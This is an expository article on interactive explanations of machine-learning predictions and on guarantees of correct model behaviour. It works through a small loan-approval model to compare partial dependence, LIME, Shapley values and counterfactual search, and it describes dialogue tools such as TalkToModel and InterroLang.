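# Interactive explanations of model predictions and guarantees of correct model behaviour

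## Models, predictions and what people want to know about them

A person who applies for a loan may get the answer from a machine-learning model, which is a function, learned from data, that maps an input to an output. The output for one input is a prediction, which can be a class ("approve" or "refuse"), a number or a piece of text. An applicant who is refused will probably ask why, and both she and the bank employee who signs the letter may ask whether they can rely on the prediction. To answer the first question, researchers have built interactive explanation interfaces, which are software that lets a person put successive questions to a model about its predictions and get computed answers, for instance by moving a slider for income and watching the decision change. To answer the second, they have looked for guarantees. A guarantee is a statement about a model, an explanation or an answer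 that is proved from stated assumptions, with any probability of error given.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. People use "trust" loosely, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) discusses several meanings. If trust is just confidence that the model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. If trust means being comfortable with giving up control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control should not be expected to make results worse if the model makes mistakes where people also make them, but a model with the same overall score that fails on cases people get right may always need a person watching.

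People's questions also depend on their job. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers handing a model over to the people who will use it to make decisions. The engineers supply a ranked list of influential features (a feature is one component of the input, such as the applicant's income) and believe that they have explained the model. The decision-makers want to know why one feature outranks another, how the prediction would change under some feasible intervention, and whether the data sources are reliable in all operating conditions. Paterakis and colleagues compiled 112 questions for domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, covering the data and the training as well as the output. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*,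 a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that regulators may ask whether a system meets stated requirements, and an explanation of one decision can't settle that.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Take a bank whose model uses three yes/no features: good credit history (H), high income (I) and small loan (L). The model approves an application when H holds and at least one of I and L holds:

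$$f = H \land (I \lor L)$$

The bank also has a written policy that only customers with a high income can get a loan. Suppose that loan officers used to approve small loans for customers with good histories regardless of income, and that the model learned this pattern from their records, so it breaks the policy although no one intended it to. Three yes/no features make $2^3 = 8$ possible profiles.

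| H | I | L | Model's output | Within the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | yes |
| yes | yes | no | approve | yes |
| yes | no | yes | approve | **no** |
| yes | no | no | refuse | yes |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | yes |
| no | yes | no | refuse | yes |
| no | no | yes | refuse | yes |
| no | no | no | refuse | yes |

The model approves three profiles, and one of these approvals (H and L without I) breaks the policy. Anyone can find the breach by reading the table, but with 30 yes/no features the table would have more than a billion rows.

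The rule is also short enough to read. Phillips and colleagues call a model of this sort self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation, and count decision trees and regression models among the common examples. For a large neural network, people usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which separate software computes afterwards, often just by querying the model on chosen inputs. Researchers disagree about whether anyone needs an unreadable model, and some hold that readable models are less accurate. Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues review, answers that in many cases they are not, and that for high-stakes decisions people should avoid an opaque model unless they can prove that no readable one matches its accuracy. If that holds for lending, much post-hoc explanation of credit models is unnecessary. Readability wouldn't remove the breach, because the loan model is already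 fully readable and still approves a profile that it shouldn't.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction (or a few), and a global one concerns the model over all its inputs. One global measure of a feature's importance is how often changing that feature alone changes the model's output. In the loan model, changing credit history (H) changes the output in three of the four pairs of profiles that differ only in H. Changing income (I) does so in one pair out of four, as does changing loan size (L). By this measure, credit history matters most, and income and loan size matter equally. But income matters more than loan size for an applicant with a good history and a high income who wants a large loan. With a low income she would be refused, whereas with a smaller loan she would still be approved.

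Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation can match a model near one input without matching it elsewhere. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and they concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. So they settle for a match near the input.

### The explanation, the prediction and the behaviour

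A guarantee offered to the bank could be that an explanation is true of the model, that a single prediction is right, or that the model's behaviour meets the policy on every input. A loan prediction is "right" here if an approved applicant repays or a refused applicant would not have repaid.

The model approves an applicant who has all three features, and she repays the loan, so the prediction is right. A bank employee tells her that the model would have refused her without her high income. This explanation is plausible to anyone who knows the policy, but it is false, and so not faithful to the model, because her history and the small loan would have been enough for approval.

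An explanation can also be correct when the prediction is wrong. Suppose an applicant with a good history, a high income and a large loan is approved, and the employee correctly tells her that her history and income together were enough. She then loses her job and defaults. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy in the same way. They add that decision accuracy had established measures by 2021, while researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

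Correct predictions made for bad reasons also occur outside toy examples. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations of single predictions highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, so there was little reason to expect similar accuracy on text from elsewhere. The explanations looked bad but were useful because they exposed this problem. Readers would have preferred a list of theological words, but it would have misled them about how the classifier worked.

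Both of the loan applicants described so far have high incomes, so their approvals comply with the policy. However well the bank understands those two decisions, it won't learn from them that the model breaks the policy for someone else. That person may be a customer with a good history, a modest income and a small loan. The model approves her, the employee gives her the true reason, and she repays on time. The prediction and the explanation are both correct, but the approval still breaks the policy because her income is too low.

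The bank could delete the small-loan clause, which leaves $H \land I$. The repaired model meets the policy on all eight possible profiles, so checking the table amounts to a proof. But some people with good histories and high incomes default, so the proof doesn't establish whether a given approval is right. The repair may even make the predictions worse. If nine in ten of the applicants with H and L but not I would have repaid, the repair raises the error rate among them from one in ten to nine in ten. The proof also doesn't prevent false explanations. An employee could still tell a customer that the small loan counted in her favour, even though the repaired model ignores loan size.

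A policy can be proved in this way once it is written as a specification, an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The bank's specification is that whenever the output is "approve", I holds. This specification is weak because a model that refuses everyone meets it, so the bank would also need to specify whom to approve.

Real rules are seldom so exact. The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive has a similar rule, under which a lender may grant credit only when the creditworthiness assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations (Library of Congress, 2023). Someone has to decide what counts as "likely", and on what data, before anyone can prove that a model complies. From 20 November 2026, a consumer can also ask for a person to review an assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, according to the Romanian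 news report *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (caleaeuropeana.ro, 2026). A certificate that the model obeys the policy would be of limited help to that reviewer, who has to judge whether the model got this particular applicant right.

A guarantee on that question is hard to give. Two applicants with the same three features get the same decision from any fixed rule that uses only those features, so if one repays and the other defaults, the rule is wrong about one of them. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) offers a weaker guarantee, based on a trust score that rates a prediction by the position of the input relative to other data points. It proves that, under certain statistical conditions and with high probability, a high score indicates that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the best possible rule given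 the available features but can still be wrong about a particular person. In experiments, the score identified trustworthy and suspicious predictions better than the classifier's own reported confidence did, though only for data with a low to medium number of dimensions.

### Where the two lines of work came from

The interfaces belong to a tradition of visual and interactive data analysis. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) cite the statistician John Tukey, who argued in 1962 for exploring data with graphs and repeated questions as well as testing hypotheses. They think exploring a finished model can play a similar role. One early step was the "explanatory debugging" of Kulesza and colleagues, in which users correct a model by giving feedback on its explanations. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues observed that most methods still gave one explanation and allowed no follow-up, and they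 knew of no system that could ask the user questions. By 2025 people could ask a chat-based language model to justify or clarify its answer, but Biecek and Samek still regard natural and faithful replies to users' questions as an open problem.

Guarantees of correct model behaviour come from logic, statistics and program verification, where the custom is to write a specification first and then prove that the program meets it. In formal verification of a model, a program proves that the model meets a specification on every input in a stated set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xue's (2025) doctoral dissertation, follows this tradition. Xue argues that nobody can engineer trust without a clear definition of correct behaviour, and that the definition is of no use until someone checks the model against it. But a verified model remains a black box to its users, and the explanations that might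 help them understand it can be as brittle as the model itself. Xue therefore extends guarantees to explanations. Some explanations pick out a set of features that is enough on its own to give the model's prediction. Xue's methods certify how reliably the prediction stays the same when a few more features of the same input are added to that set.

Biecek and Samek reach a similar view, starting from interfaces. They propose a discipline called Model Science, which studies the trained model and has four "pillars": verification, explanation, control and interface. Control covers methods for changing what a model does, preferably without complete retraining; deleting the small-loan clause is a trivial case. The interface is where people question the model, and it is meant to help them rely on the model when it is right and be careful when it may not be. So far this is a research programme, which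 the paper supports with a collection of cases, including one about Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained sentences nobody had spoken, too few to noticeably change an average accuracy score, and that 38% of these inventions included harmful or violent language.

Biecek and Samek use "verification" to mean testing under strict protocols, which is weaker than proof. They rank the tests by difficulty. In the easiest, developers test a model on its own training data, and in the next, on a random sample that they set aside. Harder tests use data from a later period or another region, as audit teams in financial institutions do for credit-scoring models. In the two hardest, somebody searches for inputs on which the model fails, first without and then with access to its internals. The loan model would probably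 pass the easier tests. If past loan officers approved small loans to people with modest incomes, the model agrees with the records, and a sample of old applications would reveal no problem. Someone who had read the policy and was searching for failures would try a low-income applicant almost at once. But a search that finds no failures may have missed a bad row in the table, which is a real possibility for a model with a billion rows.

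## The questions a user can ask and how each is answered

A user who tries a low-income applicant on the loan model is in effect asking it a question, and most questions people ask models fall into a few types. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, gathered these types into a question bank. They listed what existing explanation methods could compute and the user questions each method could answer, then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. The bank has nine categories. Good documentation can largely answer the questions in three of them, which cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. Answering the questions in the other six requires computation on the model.

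| Question | Example for the loan model | Usual computation |
|---|---|---|
| How (in general)? | What effect does income have across all applicants? | Partial dependence |
| Why? | Why did the model approve this applicant? | LIME or Shapley values |
| Why not? | Why didn't the model refuse her? | Counterfactual search |
| What if? | What if her income were low? | Re-running the model on an edited input |
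| How to be that? | What would have to change for a refusal? | Counterfactual search |
| How to still be this? | What could change without losing the approval? | Search for features that are enough to fix the result |

Questions are only loosely paired with methods. The longer guide in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) lists partial dependence under both "how" and "what if", and the paper stresses that the guide is only a suggestion. The question bank also doesn't cover 46 of the 170 user questions that came up in the IBM interviews, including questions about how a system changes over time and follow-ups about why a model uses a certain feature at all. These interviews recorded designers' reports of what users ask, rather than questions from users themselves.

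The applicant in the examples below has a good history (H), a high income (I) and a small loan (L), and the model approves her. "Approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, so an average output is an approval rate. All eight profiles are equally likely, so the overall approval rate is 3/8.

### What if: editing the input and running the model again

The simplest computation copies the applicant's profile, changes one or more features, runs the model on the copy and compares the two outputs. If the applicant's income is low instead of high, she still gets her loan, because $1 \land (0 \lor 1) = 1$. She also gets it if she instead asks for a large loan, but not if she has a poor history.

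These answers are exact because they are the model's own outputs, but each one covers a single profile. For example, a model might approve an applicant with either a low income or a large loan, but refuse one with both. Someone who tries each change separately sees "approve" both times and may well conclude that neither feature matters. In the loan-approval study in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), participants could edit a profile with eleven features and see the new prediction. Even if all eleven were yes/no features, there would be 2,048 possible profiles, so a person has to choose which edits to try.

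Editing one feature also leaves every other feature as it was. A real drop in income might lead to missed payments and a worse credit history, but the edited profile won't include these unless the user adds them.

### How in general: partial dependence

Partial dependence applies the same kind of edit to everyone. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, define the value for feature $j$ at setting $v$, over a dataset $B$, as

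$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f(b \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } v)$$

The software sets every applicant's income to "low", leaves the other features alone, runs the model on each row and averages the outputs. The model approves two of the eight edited rows, so the average is 1/4. With every income set to "high", it approves four, so the average is 1/2. The plot for income therefore rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The plot for loan size is identical, and the one for credit history rises from 0 to 3/4.

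The 25-percentage-point rise in the income plot is an average, and no applicant in the table gains that amount. A high income takes an applicant with a good history who wants a large loan from certain refusal to certain approval, and it changes nothing for everyone else. An individual conditional expectation plot shows this by drawing one line per applicant. The approved applicant's line is flat at 1. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) points out that averaging can hide even more, because the average can be a flat line if a feature raises the output for half the data and lowers it for the other half. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends showing the individual lines next to the average, or plotting two features together.

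For the loan model, the two-feature version is informative. The average output is 1/2 when income is high, when the loan is small, and when both hold, and it is 0 when neither holds. Wettenstein and her or his co-authors' formula for the interaction of two features takes the joint value, subtracts the two single values and adds back the overall average:

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac38 = -\tfrac18$$

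The minus sign means that a high income and a small loan together add less than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if either can substitute for the other.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Thirty features form 435 pairs and far more groups of three or more. For models built from decision trees, Wettenstein and colleagues computed the interaction values of every subset of features on a dataset of 400,000 rows in five minutes. They estimate that the best earlier method would need over a million years. Their method makes the computation practical for these models, but the output is still too long for anyone to read in full.

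Partial dependence also builds rows that may never occur. Suppose nearly all of the bank's low-income customers ask for small loans. Setting everyone's income to "low" creates many low-income customers with large loans, and they count as much in the average as realistic customers do. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects for such data. This method measures how the prediction changes over a small interval of the feature, using only data points with nearby values, then adds up the changes.

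### Why: fitting a simple model around one prediction

A partial dependence plot is the same for every applicant, so it can't explain why the model approved a particular one. To explain single predictions, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates the model near the input with a weighted sum of a few features.

The procedure first describes the input as a set of parts that can be on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It switches off random selections of parts, runs the model on each altered version and gives versions close to the original more weight. Then it looks for the weighted sum $g$ that minimises

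$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A cap on the number of features keeps the result readable. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

With eight profiles there is no need to sample, and the fit can use each profile once. Let $D^2$ be the number of features that differ from the applicant's, and choose $\sigma$ so that each difference halves the weight. The best fit is then

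$$g = -\tfrac{8}{27} + \tfrac{8}{9}H + \tfrac{2}{9}I + \tfrac{2}{9}L$$

In this explanation, credit history has four times the weight of income or loan size. The formula gives the applicant 28/27, slightly more than the true output of 1. If she asked for a large loan, it would give her 22/27, although the model would still approve her. A weighted sum subtracts a fixed amount whenever a given feature is switched off, but the model's output stays at 1 when income or loan size alone is switched off and falls to 0 when both are. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form when a model is highly nonlinear near the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of how good the fit is. Here the formula accounts for 9/11 (about 82%) of the weighted variation in the outputs.

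The coefficients also depend on $\sigma$, which someone has to choose. If each difference cuts a profile's weight to a tenth, the coefficients are 0.99 for history and 0.08 for income. If all eight profiles count equally, they are 0.75 and 0.25. A user who sees the coefficients as three bars can't tell which setting produced them. In larger models, random sampling also makes the coefficients vary, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this variation as a source of uncertainty that users should know about.

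Speed matters when people ask questions interactively. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one from the image network Inception.

### Why: sharing out the prediction with Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses them to divide a prediction among the features.

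The method requires a value $v(S)$ for each set of features $S$. Here, $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ stay at the applicant's values and the others vary over the eight profiles.

| Features held fixed | none | H | I | L | H, I | H, L | I, L | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Now fix the features one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. In the order H, I, L, the average goes from 3/8 to 3/4, then to 1, and stays there, so H gets 3/8, I gets 1/4 and L gets nothing. In the order H, L, I, loan size gets the 1/4 and income gets nothing. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders, or equivalently

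$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. History earns 3/8 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes second or last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_H = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac38 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac{11}{24}$$

Income adds 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, 1/4 in the order H, I, L, and nothing in the other three. Its average over the six orders is 2/24, and the average for loan size is the same. The three values sum to 15/24, which is the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 3/8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and the LIME fit above doesn't have it.

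The three numbers don't show that income and loan size can stand in for each other. Compare a different model that computes the score

$$-\tfrac{6}{24} + \tfrac{22}{24}H + \tfrac{4}{24}I + \tfrac{4}{24}L$$

The second model also gives this applicant 1, averages 3/8 over the eight profiles and has Shapley values of 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24. But in this model a low income lowers the output by 4/24 whatever the size of the loan. The attributions alone therefore can't distinguish the two models. The value 11/24 also doesn't measure the effect of a poor history on this applicant, which would lower the loan model's output from 1 to 0.

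Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from the claim that they are unique. Lundberg and Lee argued that they are the only attributions of this additive form with local accuracy and two other reasonable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a counterexample that uses one fixed order of the features instead of averaging over all orders. For the loan model, the fixed order H, I, L would give income 1/4 and loan size 0, even though the model treats the two alike. Ruling this out requires a condition that interchangeable features get equal shares, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a condition of that sort in its proof of uniqueness.

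The number of sets doubles with every extra feature. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact computation is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems that computer scientists regard as harder than NP-hard ones. Most software for neural networks therefore estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is a LIME-style fit with different weights. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and with three features, the six sets in between are weighted equally. Applied to the averages in the table above, Kernel SHAP again returns 11/24, 2/24 and 2/24.

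### What the applicant is compared with

These Shapley values all explain how the applicant's prediction differs from the average prediction over eight equally likely profiles. It is just as easy to compare the applicant with a single baseline profile, using its values for the features not in $S$, or to do this with every row of a background dataset and average the results. The next table uses the same model and applicant throughout.

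| Compared with | H | I | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles | 11/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 | 15/24 |
| Poor history, low income, large loan | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Good history, low income, large loan | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The four profiles with a good history | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| The three profiles that the model approves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Credit history ranges from the most important feature to an irrelevant one across the rows, yet every row is correct. If the background data come from a branch that only sees customers with good credit histories, credit history can't explain why this applicant did better than the others there, even though the model refuses everyone without a good history. If the applicant is compared only with approved customers, there is no difference to explain.

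Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in being free to choose the baseline. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares her unchangeable features, so that the explanation covers only what she could change. But the user then has to understand the comparison, and often no baseline is obviously right.

When features are correlated, the result also depends on how the remaining features are allowed to vary. The marginal version draws them from the background data regardless of the values held fixed, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match those values. The repaired loan model, $H \land I$, does not use loan size. Suppose that half the customers in the bank's records have a high income, that those customers always ask for small loans and the others never do, and that credit history is unrelated to either. For the same applicant, the marginal version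 gives history and income 3/8 each and loan size 0. The conditional version gives history 5/12 and income and loan size 1/6 each, because in these records a small loan implies a high income. An employee relying on the conditional values would wrongly tell her that the small loan had helped.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features. The conditional version gave the unused features non-zero attributions. Users can't rely on a settled convention to avoid this. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Boetius and colleagues call the marginal one standard.

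Even with the background fixed, someone must choose which output to explain. A credit model may produce a probability, the log-odds and a yes/no decision, all from the same calculation. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared the Shapley values of these outputs and found that the choice of output can change which feature matters most, and even whether a feature helped or hurt.

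### Why not, and how to get another result

People often ask "why" when something surprises them, and then they usually mean "why this and not what I expected?" The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed found that their tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One designer, who worked on a product for managing clothing stock, said LIME could show that a pair of jeans would not sell because of its boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

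A counterfactual search looks for the closest input that gets the other result:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x' \in F} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $F$ is the set of changes that count as feasible. For yes/no features a simple distance adds up a cost $c_j$ for each feature that changes:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j c_j\,|x_j - x'_j|$$

When each change counts as 1, the search checks the three single changes first. Only changing the credit history (H) turns the approval into a refusal, so that is the smallest change. The next alternative, a low income together with a large loan, has distance 2.

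As with LIME, a person has to choose the settings. If a change of history adds 3 to the distance, the nearest refused case differs in income and loan size. For numerical features, the distance usually divides each change by the feature's typical spread, since otherwise a difference of 100 euros in income would outweigh one of 50 years in age. The feasible set can hold some features fixed, let others move in only one direction (age can only increase), and link features, so that a larger loan means larger repayments. With a handful of features, the program can check every candidate in order of distance. For big models, it relies on a solver or a heuristic search, and a heuristic may miss the closest case.

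These constraints matter most to applicants the model has rejected. An applicant with a good credit history and a low income who requests a large loan could get approval by earning more or borrowing less. The two changes are equally small, but only borrowing less is likely to be possible this week. Some tools return several different counterfactuals for this reason.

A single counterfactual shows only one way the decision could have changed, though. "Your credit history would have had to be poor" is true of the approved applicant, but it omits that changes to income and loan size together would also have led to a refusal. The search also ignores the bank's policy, so it suggests a smaller loan to the low-income applicant, which leads to an approval that the policy forbids.

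### How to keep this result

A user can also ask the reverse question of how much could change without affecting the decision. The software holds a set of features fixed, lets the others take every value in a stated range and checks whether the output ever changes. With history and income fixed, the model approves the applicant whatever the size of her loan. With history and loan size fixed, it approves her whatever her income. History alone isn't enough, because the model refuses one of the four profiles with a good history. Each pair is a sufficient explanation, and programs can prove sufficiency for much larger models too.

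A user who sees only the pair "good history and high income" may wrongly take it to mean that the high income was necessary.

### Asking several questions in a row

Every answer so far condenses the model's eight outputs into a few numbers or a single case, and different answers discard different information. For example, a bank employee might start from the Shapley values and see that income and loan size have small, equal shares. She asks what would happen with a low income, and the model still approves. She learns that the model breaks the bank's policy, which no attribution had shown. She then tries a large loan with the high income restored (approve) and a large loan with a low income (refuse), and learns that either feature can replace the other.

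Together with the original prediction, these edits cover all four profiles with a good history. She then asks for the partial dependence value for a poor history, which is 0. Because this value is an average and no output can be negative, the model must refuse all four remaining profiles. She has now reconstructed the whole table from one prediction, three edits and one average, and neither the edits nor the average would have been enough alone.

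That works because the model is tiny. With thirty features she could never go through the whole table, and asking questions in sequence would help because each answer would guide her choice of the next. People do seem to want to proceed this way. Liao and colleagues interviewed doctors and research nurses for a hospital system that predicts patients' risks, and one participant with long experience of AI systems came up with twelve questions. Her questions began with why a patient was at risk, moved on to what she could change in the patient's care, and ended with the algorithm and its training data. Such interviews are evidence of what people would like to ask, but not that they understand a model better afterwards.

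A sequence of edits can also mislead a user who stops too early. After the first two single edits, the employee had seen "approve" twice and could have concluded that income and loan size were irrelevant. Comparing methods can mislead users too. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents an interface that offers LIME, SHAP and two other methods. For the loan applicant, the fits above would give credit history 8/9 under LIME and 11/24 under SHAP. Both numbers are correct for what each method computes, but a user who doesn't know that the methods compute different quantities could reasonably think that one number is wrong.

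## Dashboards, dialogue systems and language-model assistants

Questioning the loan model as that employee did requires software that runs the right computation on request. Early tools for this were mostly visual. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes Google's What-If Tool, which lets a user pick a data point, edit its features by hand and see how the prediction changes. The user can also look up the most similar data point with a different prediction. The Language Interpretability Tool is a dashboard for models that process text.

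Dashboards like these leave the user to decide what to look at next. In *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) tried to give this exploration a structure. They sort explanations by subject (one prediction, the whole model or the data) and by what they show (the contributions of the features, the effect of varying one feature, or how common different values are). Their grammar is a set of formal rules, like those that define a programming language, that fix which kinds of explanation can follow one another.

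Their example is a model that estimates footballers' market values and puts Cristiano Ronaldo's at 38 million euros. An attribution shows that age is the only feature lowering his estimate. The next plot varies his age while holding the other features fixed, and the estimate changes more than threefold. A histogram then shows that the vast majority of players in the data are younger than he is, so the model may be unreliable for someone of his age, which the attribution alone does not reveal.

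For the loan applicant, an employee following the same route would go from the small Shapley value for income to her flat income profile and then to the rising partial dependence plot. But the grammar's only profile for a single applicant varies one feature at a time, so it wouldn't lead the employee to try a low income together with a large loan.

Baniecki and Biecek built modelStudio, which computes explanations in advance and saves them as a web page anyone can open. Baniecki and colleagues consider the What-If Tool's interface a barrier for non-technical users, but they are comparing it with their own product.

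Dashboards were still the most common interactive design in the 100 user-study articles that Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*. Of the 85 articles that described their explanation design, 44 used interactive interfaces and 42 used static ones (one used both). Twenty-one of the interactive interfaces were dashboards and four were chatbots. These counts include research prototypes as well as finished products. Zhang and colleagues ran their searches in September 2023 and January 2024, too early to include the language-model assistants of 2024 and 2025.

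People who use explanations at work seem to want to discuss them in conversation with the system. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used methods such as LIME and SHAP. All but one disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them, which is understandable, since only 11 knew the technical details of LIME and none knew those of any other method. But people who don't understand the methods can't easily tell whether the system has chosen well.

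### One question through TalkToModel

Some of the same researchers built TalkToModel, a dialogue system for classifiers that work on tables of data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe its three stages in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model translates the typed question into a short program, the system runs the program against the classifier and the data, and templates, rather than the language model, turn the result into sentences.

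Before any conversation starts, the system builds a grammar from the names and values of the features. For the loan model, a program could refer to credit history, income and loan size but not, for example, to age. The system then fills question templates with the feature names, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs. It trains the language model T5 on these pairs. As T5 writes a program, the system assigns zero probability to any continuation that would break the grammar.

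Suppose the approved applicant is customer 7, and an employee types "Would she still get the loan if her income were low?" In simplified notation, the correct program is

```
filter(customer = 7)
change(income = low)
predict
```

The first line selects her row, the second edits a copy of it and the third runs the loan model, which returns "approve". The template then produces a sentence stating that the model predicts approval for customer 7 with income set to low.

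The grammar ensures that the program can run, but not that it matches the question. If T5 leaves out the filter, the program sets every customer's income to low and reports that the model approves 25% of them. The figure is correct, but the employee asked about one customer. TalkToModel's replies state which rows they cover and what the program changed, so she can catch the mistake if she reads closely.

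Follow-up questions are harder. TalkToModel has operations that retrieve the last filter and the last computation, so "she" still means customer 7 in the next question. But suppose the employee then asks "What if she wanted a large loan?" without saying whether her income should stay low. A program that keeps the low income and one that restores her real income are both reasonable readings of the question, but the model refuses the loan in the first case and approves it in the second.

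A "why" question requires a choice of method. Unless the user asks for a particular one, TalkToModel computes LIME with four different distance settings and Kernel SHAP, and keeps the explanation with the highest score on

$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_{n}^{(k)})\bigr|$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{n}^{(k)}$ is a copy of the input with random changes to the $k$ features that the method ranks highest, and $K$ is half the number of features, rounded down. Changing the features that matter most should change the prediction most. For a categorical feature, the system draws a new value from the data 30% of the time.

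With three features, $K = 1$, so only the top-ranked feature counts. LIME and SHAP both rank credit history first for this applicant. Half of the redrawn values are the same as her own, so her history turns poor in about 15% of the copies, and both methods score about 0.15. The score depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't distinguish LIME's 8/9 for history from SHAP's 11/24. When scores are this close, the system selects the method whose ranking changes less under small changes to the input. This tie-break is sensible, but it doesn't determine which of the two numbers the employee needs.

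The templates can also add a judgement to the computed result. In a sample conversation about diabetes, body mass index has a computed average rank of 2.86 among eight features, and the reply describes it as "highly important". That description depends on a threshold the developers chose.

To measure parsing accuracy, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions and their correct programs for each of three datasets, and paid crowd workers to rephrase every question eight times. After discarding poor rephrasings, they had 200 questions about German credit data, 190 about diabetes and 146 about COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. The largest T5 model produced the exact program for 63.5%, 76.8% and 66.4% of these questions, respectively. For programs whose structure did not occur in the training data, accuracy fell to 44.6%, 51.2% and 24.1%.

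Slack and colleagues describe this as a high degree of accuracy, but more than a third of the programs on the credit data were wrong under exact matching, which is a strict test because two different programs can give the same answer. In the user study, the conversational part of the system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 inputs. However, the participants worked through set questions about basic tasks, and the count might not include questions that the system misread but answered fluently.

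### Text models, and one model for everything

In *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues adapted TalkToModel to text classifiers, including one that detects hate speech. Text has no columns, such as income, for the user to edit. Instead, she can ask which words mattered most, request a rewritten text that gets a different prediction, look for similar training examples or type in her own text. InterroLang also replaces TalkToModel's parser with BERT, a fairly small language model, and trained add-ons called adapters. One adapter identifies the type of question and another picks out details such as the number of the example.

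InterroLang can also justify a prediction in free text. A separate language model writes the justification from the input and the classifier's prediction. The improved version uses Dolly for this, prompted with sample justifications from ChatGPT. Dolly has no access to the classifier's computation, so it can only give reasons why somebody might call the text hateful. The word attributions, by contrast, come from Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the classifier's own gradients (how its output responds to small changes in the input).

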